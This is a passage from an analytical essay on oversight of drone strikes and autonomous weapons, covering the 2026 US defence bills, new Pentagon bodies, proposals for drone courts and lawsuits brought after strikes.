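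A backup is also of little use if it fails for the same reason as the original safeguard. Suppose the Pentagon's own reviews let through one unacceptable weapon in ten, and later review misses one in five. If the two fail independently, one unacceptable weapon in 50 escapes both. But if the same defense secretary relaxes the directive, cuts the testing staff and withholds the records, the weapons that escape the first check will tend to escape the second, and the figure could approach one in ten. This is a good reason to put both the safeguard and the overseer's access into law, where one official can't weaken them together.

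### The Senate committee's text of June 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do part of this in its draft of the annual defence authorization bill. It approved the draft on 10 June 2026 by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

The draft would write the directive's senior reviews into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer abolish them with a memo. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that it would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene in an attack or end it, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind the selection of targets and maintain a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour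 and near misses.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted to ban.

The records would be the most valuable part of the draft for a later overseer, because they would show what the software had proposed and why. But to detect nominal approval, the overseer also needs to know what the officer did with the proposal, and the Arms Control Association's summary mentions only the data and logic.

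The repository would be better at catching machine faults than at catching a lack of human judgement. An operator whose drone turns towards the wrong vehicle will probably notice the error and can report it, but an officer who approves a sound proposal in three seconds has no malfunction to report. If thousands of officers do the same, the repository could remain almost empty while the software decides whom to attack. An overseer would therefore also have to review random samples of ordinary engagements.

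### The Kelly and Schiff bills

Several Democrats introduced bills in the weeks around the committee's vote. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a former Navy combat pilot, proposed the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and Senator Adam Schiff of California proposed the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. The committee mostly followed a third bill, from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but also took substantial parts of Kelly's.

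| | Kelly's bill | Schiff's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and other military AI | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, rank, recommend or attack targets |
| Human responsibility | Commanders and operators must be able to understand, supervise and stop the system | One designated commander is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements |
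| Loss of communications | Manual control, where appropriate to the design | No attacks on targets that a person has not previously selected |
| Records | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions, as far as practicable | The same, plus the identity of the designated commander |
| Approval | The Pentagon's testing director certifies certain weapons before fielding | Three senior officials check a system before development, and it needs approval again before fielding |

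Two qualifications weaken Kelly's requirements. The Pentagon would have to meet each design rule only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the rules on supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company that builds a drone without a radio link could argue that supervision in flight is not appropriate to the drone's design.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that Kelly's amendment would override Trump's order by blocking the elimination of human involvement in attacks. The amendment would probably make the directive harder to weaken seriously, but Kelly's bill would still allow the military to field weapons that can select and attack targets without human supervision, under certain conditions.

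Schiff's bill deals more directly with a drone that has lost its link. The drone could keep steering towards a tank that its operator had marked, but could not pick a new target by itself. The bill is less clear about broader orders, because the rule also refers to "general classes or specific types of targets" that a person has not previously selected. A force might argue that an officer who orders attacks on army trucks has selected the whole type. That reading would allow the drones to keep sorting army trucks from civilian ones around a town with nobody able to call them off.

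Another part of Schiff's bill would limit the damage. Designers would have to build each system to complete its attacks within a set time and area, against a set group of targets. A system that could not do so would have to stop until people had reassessed the engagement. A designated commander would also have to review any major expansion of the targets or the area.

Schiff defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. This makes it harder to blame a lieutenant for a general's decision. But a general who is formally accountable for thousands of engagements can't examine each one, so his control might become another nominal approval under the law. The option of naming one commander for a "class of engagements" is more realistic, because a general can decide what kind of target to attack and where.

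Kelly's bill would do more to support review of drone use as a whole. Operators would have to report cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. An overseer could then compare the mistakes that people caught with those they missed, and estimate how effective the human check was. Operators could also report concerns without fear of reprisal. The defence committees would receive a classified briefing on trends and systemic risks at least twice a year.

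The briefing would give Congress a regular look at the aggregate record, which it has seldom had. But Pentagon staff would identify the trends, and the bill would not give the committees a right to draw their own sample. If the staff had not noticed that approvals were becoming a formality, or preferred not to mention it, it would not appear in the briefing.

### The House version and the December compromise

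Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft, summarised in its *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover software that helps people decide on the use of force. This includes what the committee calls systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" such decisions. Section 1501 would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents.

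In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension to planning software a "big change". He pointed out that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another. Software may weigh the same factors, but nobody can easily see how. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, agreed that such software needed congressional oversight but worried that the Pentagon would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

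The House draft has the better scope, because it includes the software most likely to lead to approval in name only. But the Senate committee's text has firmer requirements, while the House would leave the detailed policy to the Pentagon, which the president had just told to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

The full Senate never passed its committee's bill. On 14 July, a motion to begin considering it received 50 votes in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026), short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its own bill on 22 July. Negotiators combined that bill with the Senate committee's draft, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on 8 December.

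The negotiated bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its first two titles, on procurement and on research and testing, include sections on limiting cuts to the Reaper fleet, test corridors for small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, but no heading in them refers to human judgement over the use of force. The June provisions could still be elsewhere in the bill, because the House committee had put its own AI provisions in a later title, on cyberspace.

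When the committees released the text, both chambers still had to pass it and the president had to sign it, so any June provisions the negotiators had kept were not yet law. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the bill sets no limits on the war with Iran. A Congress that would not restrict a war it had not authorised may also hesitate to halt the use of a weapon in that war. Kelly had voted against the Senate committee's bill in June, although it contained his provisions, because he did not want to write the administration "another blank check".

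### Managers and overseers

Hegseth has also created new posts inside the Pentagon to speed up the use of drones. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. A portfolio manager runs programmes from inside the department and has a stake in their success, although the article's headline calls the post "new oversight".

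Managers can act on some problems sooner than overseers can. A manager may learn of a software fault on the day an engineer finds it and could ground the drones that evening, whereas a congressional committee might hear of it months later. But a manager whose task is to deliver drones quickly has little incentive to look for evidence that officers have stopped making real decisions, especially if the remedy is to slow everything down.

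The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is a larger case of the same thing. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced it in a speech on 30 September 2026 and that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo under which the Pentagon plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operating capability by 1 October.

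The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons and to win "the cost exchange", meaning roughly that American drones should cost less than what they destroy. The two officials setting it up report directly to Hegseth. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to their memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes. Congress could lose a good opportunity to attach conditions if the Pentagon assembles much of the command without waiting for a law.

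A single command could still make review of the whole easier. Its headquarters could require every unit to record approvals, refusals and software versions in the same way, so that an inspector could draw a sample from one list. Congress could authorise the command on condition that it keeps these uniform records and gives somebody outside it the right to read the list.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had its own plan for such a command in June. Its summary describes the bill as "permitting" a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, and a committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that the command would receive "some test and evaluation authorities". It makes sense for a command to test what its troops will use, but relying on those tests alone makes less sense because the command would be judging weapons it exists to promote.

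The Pentagon already has a more independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The committee's draft would have the office ensure that autonomous systems perform "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Kelly would go further and bar the military from fielding certain autonomous weapons without the director's certificate. The director would also have to arrange for a red team to try to jam, spoof and manipulate each one, and the weapon would need new tests after any significant software update.

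But the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The negotiated defence bill has a section on the office's deputy directors and annual reports, so Congress evidently expects the office to continue. With a third of its money and more weapons to test, the office could delay the weapons or start certifying ones it had barely examined. In the second case, an overseer who later investigated a bad strike would have to work out whether anyone had really tested the drone before certifying it.

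## Why these bodies seldom stop a particular strike

Congress can keep a class of weapon out of service by refusing to fund it or by demanding more tests. Once the weapon is in use, hardly anyone outside the force can stop a crew from firing it at a particular person. The Reaper crew in Afghanistan who refused a shot knew about the attack before it happened, had watched the man long enough to doubt that he was a Taliban fighter, and controlled the missile. To stop a strike, an outside body would also need advance notice, enough information to judge it, and authority to forbid it.

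An oversight body can stop a particular strike only if it has advance warning, enough information to judge the strike, and the power to veto it. A committee with a day's warning and a veto could do little if it had only a name and a map reference. Without a veto, an inspector general who had a day's warning and the whole file could only ask the commander to reconsider.

### Deadlines that start after the attack

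Most oversight bodies get no notice before a strike. The main deadlines and some actual delays, counted from the moment of attack, are as follows.

| Time after the attack | What overseers or the public receive | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Written notice to the US defence committees | Required by law |
| Up to 72 hours | Notice of an autonomous deployment, counted from its authorisation | Proposed |
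| Two weeks | A state's public reason for striking without the other country's consent | Proposed |
| 17 days | The prime minister's statement to Parliament on the Raqqa strike | Actual, 2015 |
| Up to three months | A quarterly briefing to Congress on missions to kill or capture | Requested by Congress |
| Over 15 months | The Pentagon's count of deaths from its April 2025 strikes in Yemen | Actual, 2026 |
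| 20 months | The Intelligence and Security Committee's report on the Raqqa strike | Actual, 2017 |
| About seven years | The Pentagon's acknowledgement of the boy killed near El Burr, Somalia | Actual |

Cutting the 48 hours to one hour would let investigators ask for video while memories were fresh, but the request would still come too late to save the person killed.

A few governments and committees are told something before a strike. The intelligence committees normally receive a covert-action finding in advance, but it need not mention any particular strike, and they can't veto it. Italy can refuse to let an American armed drone take off from Sigonella, but it does so as the base's host rather than as an overseer, and it can authorise a flight without examining the evidence against a target.

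### Three designs for prior approval

In early 2013, several prominent Americans suggested a court that would approve drone strikes in advance. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, said she would explore the idea. Robert Gates, defense secretary under Presidents Bush and Obama, also wanted some check on the president's power to kill American citizens. The usual model was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges approve wiretaps in secret. Brookings' *A Killing Court* argued that the idea was worth exploring because judges already have a say before the government taps a suspect's telephone.

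In *Drone Wars*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the law professor Ilya Somin (2013) argued that killing an enemy leader is lawful in war, citing the American targeting of the Japanese commander Admiral Yamamoto in the Second World War. But he worried that terrorists are hard to identify because they wear no uniforms. He cited a McClatchy Newspapers estimate that drone strikes in Pakistan killed 482 people in the year to September 2011, only eight of them senior al-Qaeda leaders. He thought the risk of error and abuse increases as a government targets more minor figures.

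Somin therefore suggested that a specialised court approve any strike on an American citizen beforehand. He was open to a quicker procedure for foreigners but thought it would be harder to design. He conceded that no system could prevent every mistake and that judges would be less useful for deciding which groups the United States was at war with.

Like the proposed drone board, a court limited to the targeting of US citizens would have had almost no cases to review. By early 2014, the United States was publicly known to have deliberately targeted only one American, Anwar al-Awlaki.

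Amos Guiora, a law professor at the University of Utah who had taken part in targeting decisions as a legal officer in the Israeli military, proposed a broader court. He first wanted to use the existing surveillance court, and argued in JURIST's *Drone Policy* (2013) that preparing a submission for judges would itself reduce errors. By 2014 he and Jeffrey Brand of the University of San Francisco had rejected that model because the surveillance court's judges normally heard only the government's side. They proposed a new Operational Security Court.

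Under their plan, the government would bring its evidence to federal judges trained in national security. A lawyer with a security clearance would represent the absent target and could cross-examine the government's witnesses. The government would have to show that the person met a narrow definition of a target, that he posed an imminent and significant threat, that it had a compelling interest in killing him, and that it could not capture him. If there was no time for a hearing, officials would file a sworn statement explaining the emergency, and the court would decide afterwards whether it had been real. *Drone Courts*, a defence of the plan by Brand, Guiora and Barela, adds that even if the court restrained nobody, its files could be used later to review the policy as a whole.

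For a planned strike, this court would have notice, information and authority. But its information would have a serious gap, because the target's lawyer could not speak to him, and he might be the only person able to explain that he was the wrong man.

Guiora and Brand's proposed court would also have narrow jurisdiction. The Daily Universe, a student newspaper at Brigham Young University, reported that it would cover planned drone attacks but not a missile from an F-16 or a commando raid. A government that expected to lose in court could therefore send a different aircraft. In her master's thesis, *The Drone Court and Due Process*, McManus (2016) compared the proposed court with the surveillance court and the military tribunals at Guantánamo Bay. She rated it the best of the three but said it needed fixed time limits for appointing the lawyer and holding the hearing.

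Reason's *To Check the President's Power of Life and Death* quotes a plan by Neal Katyal, a former acting solicitor general, for a court inside the executive branch, without judges. Expert lawyers would argue both sides and swap sides every few years. A panel of the president's most senior security advisers would decide, in writing if possible, and the congressional intelligence committees would later receive the decisions. The president could overrule the panel but would have to explain himself to Congress afterwards.

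Katyal's panel would have early notice and probably better information than any outside court, but no authority over the president. Somin argued that officials on internal panels may also hesitate to veto a strike their superiors want, either to protect their careers or because they share the president's priorities. Goldsmith (2013), in *Neal Katyal on a Drone “National Security Court” Within the Executive Branch*, doubted that the plan would add much to the reviews the government already held. He also pointed out that Katyal thought targeting decisions moved too fast for judges, but did not explain how his own panel would hear two sets of lawyers in the same time.

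### Speed and changing facts

The process for approving and carrying out drone strikes left enough time for a court hearing. According to Just Security's *The Imperative of a “Drone Court”*, leaked documents that The Intercept published in 2015 show that officials took an average of 79 days to approve a target and then had 60 days to carry out the strike. This partly rebuts critics' common objection that a drone court would be too slow.

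But the long approval process applied to people officials had selected in advance, not to targets that appear during a flight. In Kabul in 2021, analysts followed the aid worker's car for one day. Nobody had nominated him as a target beforehand, so a court that reviewed nominations would never have seen his case.

Even for a person on a list, the facts can change after a judge has approved the strike. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel until shortly before his speech *A “Drone Court”*, had seen the chances of capturing a target change several times in one night. Johnson (2013) said that judges are used to ruling on settled facts, not a "moving target". To review every strike away from the battlefield properly, he said, they would need an office in the Pentagon and access to intelligence around the clock. He thought the only question that could plausibly go to a court was whether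 the person really was a senior al-Qaeda leader plotting to kill Americans.

Stephen Vladeck, then a law professor at American University, reached a similar conclusion about Guiora and Brand's plan in Just Security's *Drone Courts*. He thought a court could settle the definition of a target beforehand, but not whether the threat was imminent or capture impossible. American courts similarly judge a police officer's use of lethal force afterward, because its legality depends on what was happening when the officer fired.

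Brand and colleagues replied that if nobody can establish these facts before a strike, nobody should have much confidence in the strike either. This is a good answer to officials who claim to be certain weeks ahead. It is less convincing when a commander keeps revising the decision until the last minute. A court could approve the listing and leave the rest to the commander, but then it could not prevent a strike that went wrong because a family had arrived at the house that evening.

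### Presidential power and routine approval

There are two constitutional objections to having judges approve strikes. First, the US Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and Johnson argued that the president may delegate decisions to officers but can't hand them to another branch of government. Second, the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes between parties. A judge who approves a wiretap is arguably taking an early step in a possible criminal case, but after a killing there will be no trial. Brand and colleagues reject this second objection because it would free the government from judicial control precisely when its action is irreversible.

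An exception for emergencies would ease the conflict with presidential power, but Vladeck expected the exception to swallow the rule.

The surveillance court's record raises a different doubt. Katyal pointed out that the court refused 11 of more than 32,000 requests from 1979 to 2011, or about one in 3,000. If officials submitted 100 names a year to a drone court that refused at the same rate, it would stop about one strike every 30 years. Goldsmith warned against reading too much into the figure, because officials prepare their applications knowing that a judge will read them. The refusal rate alone does not show whether the applications were careful or the judges undemanding.

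The Guantánamo tribunals are a more discouraging precedent. Alberto Gonzales, attorney general under President Bush, suggested reviving them to review decisions to target American citizens. Vladeck's *Targeted Killing and Judicial Review* cites a study of 102 of the tribunals' records. Every final decision was unanimous, and the tribunals usually ruled the same day.

Johnson also feared that a court would give officials a reason to learn less about their targets. If an attack on a named American needed a judge's approval and an attack on an unnamed truck driver did not, a unit would be better off not finding out who was driving the truck. Applying one procedure to everyone could avoid part of this problem, but then the judges would have thousands of cases instead of one every few years.

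Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in the Harvard Law Review's online forum that a drone court would do more to normalise targeted killing than to restrain it. He reasoned that the government has no time to go to court when a threat is truly imminent, so any case that reached the court would involve someone who was not an imminent threat. By creating the court, Congress would accept that the government may plan to kill such people. Opinio Juris' *These Aren’t the Courts We’re Looking For* (2013) likewise concluded that a court could have a role in self-defence only if imminence were defined much more loosely.

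Jaffer's argument is strong where only an imminent threat can justify a killing, as with the strikes outside armed conflict that worried Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights. It is weaker in an armed conflict, where an army may attack a sleeping enemy commander. Much of the American programme fell between these cases, since the government said it was at war with al-Qaeda in countries where it had few or no troops.

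### Suing after the strike

Vladeck and Jaffer both wanted judges to review killings afterwards. Vladeck first suggested suits for token damages in *Why a "Drone Court" Won't Work* (Vladeck, 2013) and later worked out the details. Congress would pass a law letting relatives sue the United States instead of individual officers, and the government would give up its usual immunity. A judge in Washington with experience of secret evidence would decide the case without a jury, and the government could not end it by claiming that the evidence was a state secret. Vladeck thought even a token award could deter later officials, because the ruling would establish what the law forbids.

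Rosa Brooks, who later co-chaired the Stimson Center's task force, made a proposal similar to Somin's before the same Senate subcommittee. In *The Constitutional and Counterterrorism Implications of Targeted Killing*, Brooks (2013) thought Congress could design a lawful court to approve strikes in advance, but that damages suits would offer many of the same benefits with far fewer difficulties. Judges could hear some of the evidence in private and publish edited decisions.

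Such suits would give a court information and some authority, but only after the death.

Without a special statute, American courts have turned these cases away, for different reasons at different stages. Al-Awlaki's father sued in 2010 to stop the government from killing his son. He had unusual warning because the press had reported that his son was a target. The judge dismissed the suit, describing courts as "institutionally ill-equipped" to assess battlefield decisions, and a drone killed al-Awlaki the following year.

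Al-Awlaki's family and that of another American killed with him then sued the officials responsible. In 2014 a different judge found it plausible that the government had violated al-Awlaki's right to due process, but dismissed that suit too. The plaintiffs relied on *Bivens*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision that sometimes allows people to sue federal officers for violating their constitutional rights. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts will not extend this remedy to a new kind of case if "special factors" such as national security count against it.

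Foreigners have an even harder time challenging a strike in court. In August 2012, in the Yemeni village of Khashamir, Salem bin Ali Jaber, an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda days before, asked a policeman, Waleed bin Ali Jaber, to come with him to meet three strangers. Missiles killed all five men. The families of the imam and the policeman said the strangers were the targets, and that Yemeni forces could have stopped them at a checkpoint earlier that day. The families asked an American court only to declare the strike unlawful.

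In *Ahmed Salem bin Ali Jaber v. United States of America*, the appeals court refused to consider the claim. Brown (2017) wrote for the court that the case raised a "political question", which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The court followed its own 2010 decision on an American missile attack that destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan. In *The DC Circuit Refuses to Adjudicate TVPA Claim*, the lawyer Robert Loeb (2017) agreed that the court had followed precedent, but thought it was wrong to refuse a claim that Congress had created by statute. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2017, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

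Judge Brown also wrote a separate opinion attacking the doctrine she had just used to close the courts to the families. She thought judges were right not to second-guess a single response to an unusual threat, but she found such deference wholly inadequate for a standard procedure that the government would repeat "hundreds if not thousands of times". She doubted that anyone else would help the families, calling congressional oversight "a joke" and complaining that the executive's own boards seemed more eager to excuse agencies than to hold them accountable. These are her opinions, not findings of fact.

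Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist in Syria, said that five airstrikes had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016, including one in which a drone's missile destroyed his team's vehicle. He concluded that the United States had put him on a list of people to kill, and he sued to be taken off it. A district judge let part of the suit proceed in 2018, then dismissed it in 2019 because the government said the evidence was a state secret.

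The appeals court dismissed Kareem's lawsuit on a different ground. Henderson (2021), in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel*, wrote that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him, since several other forces were fighting in the same places. Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit* reports that the Supreme Court gave no reason for declining the case. The appeals court may well have been right that someone else fired on him. But Kareem wanted to ask the government whether it had targeted him, and he had to offer evidence that it had before he could ask.

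### The Israeli ruling

Israel's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in 2006. According to Brooks, it rejected the argument that targeted killing was not a matter for judges. It held that suspected terrorists were civilians, whom the military could attack only if they were taking a direct part in hostilities. The legality of each killing therefore had to be assessed separately. The court also found that international law requires an independent investigation after the military targets a civilian on this ground.

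This duty to investigate does not depend on a complaint, so it covers victims whose relatives can't reach a court or a journalist. But the investigation begins after the person is dead. The ruling gave Israeli judges no role in approving targets, and soldiers can decide on a strike without waiting for anyone outside the military.

Brooks saw the ruling as evidence that judges can review targeted killings, and it does undermine the claim that they can't. It is weaker evidence that review changes what the military does.

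### Preventing strikes indirectly

Overseers can also prevent strikes they don't know about in advance. They can press a government to tighten its rules, as Obama's government did with the "near certainty" standard. A legislature can stop the next strike by withholding money and suspending the whole programme, but this is drastic because it also stops strikes the legislature would have approved.

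Most hopes for indirect prevention rest on deterrence, the idea that officials take more care when they expect someone to examine their decisions. This is plausible, and people with government experience believe it. Brooks, who had worked in the Pentagon, said in PBS NewsHour's *Congress Begins to Weigh In On Drone Strikes Policy* (2013) that the prospect of damages would help keep officials honest. Jaffer reports that officials often said the mere prospect of review by the surveillance court prevented error and abuse. But those officials had a reason to say this, because they were explaining the value of a court that critics called a rubber stamp.

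The available statistics are weak evidence about the effect of outside oversight. A New America representative at the 2013 Senate hearing linked a sharp fall in the number of strikes to reports that Obama had become more personally involved. That is a correlation, and it concerns supervision by the president rather than by an outside body. Brooks cited New America's estimate that 72 strikes in Pakistan in 2011 killed between three and nine civilians, and credited both better technology and stricter rules on firing. Raman and colleagues estimated the lives saved by the "near certainty" rule, but the executive imposed that rule on itself, so their estimate is also weak evidence for outside oversight. Public criticism may have contributed to the executive's decision, but nobody has measured how much.

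CNA (2014) complained that the debate about drone policy lacked any method for working out how proposed reforms would affect operations. Researchers could have learned something by comparing the CIA strikes that congressional staff watched on video with the military strikes they did not. But the targets would also have differed, and most of the files are secret.

Deterrence also depends on what happens to people whose mistakes come to light. After the Kabul strike, an inspector general published his findings and the Pentagon punished nobody. Officers who saw this might take more care to avoid embarrassment, conclude that they faced little risk, or write less down.

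### Should overseers be able to say no?

Many judges and officials think overseers should not have the power to forbid a strike. Esther Hayut, then president of Israel's Supreme Court, wrote in *The Role of the Court in Reaching Judicial Decisions* (2019) that judicial review is a key element of national security but "cannot replace" the decisions of commanders. Johnson thought the responsibility should stay with a president whom voters can remove.

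Keeping overseers out of strike decisions also has a practical benefit, because they can then criticise those decisions freely. If a judge approved a strike that killed a family, the commander could point to the judge's signature, and the court would be badly placed to investigate.

Critics object that aggregate review does not protect the person killed in the next strike. Brand and colleagues argue that only a hearing beforehand can hold the government to account in time to make a difference to the target. Even the judge who dismissed Kareem's suit in 2019 began the opinion in *Bilal Abdul Kareem v. Gina Cheri Haspel* by asking whether any constitutional right matters more than a fair procedure before the state kills someone.

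Suppose a force harms civilians in 20 of its 200 strikes one year, and reforms that follow a review cut this to 10 the next. The review did a great deal of good, but nobody can identify the people it saved, and it did not help those who died in the 10 strikes that still harmed civilians. It would be hard to justify to their families a system in which the force learned from earlier deaths but nobody outside it had a chance to prevent these ones.

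That is a strong argument for reviewing planned killings in advance when there is time. But a court that reviewed strikes on named people would not have protected the children at Minab, because the target on the military's list was a building.
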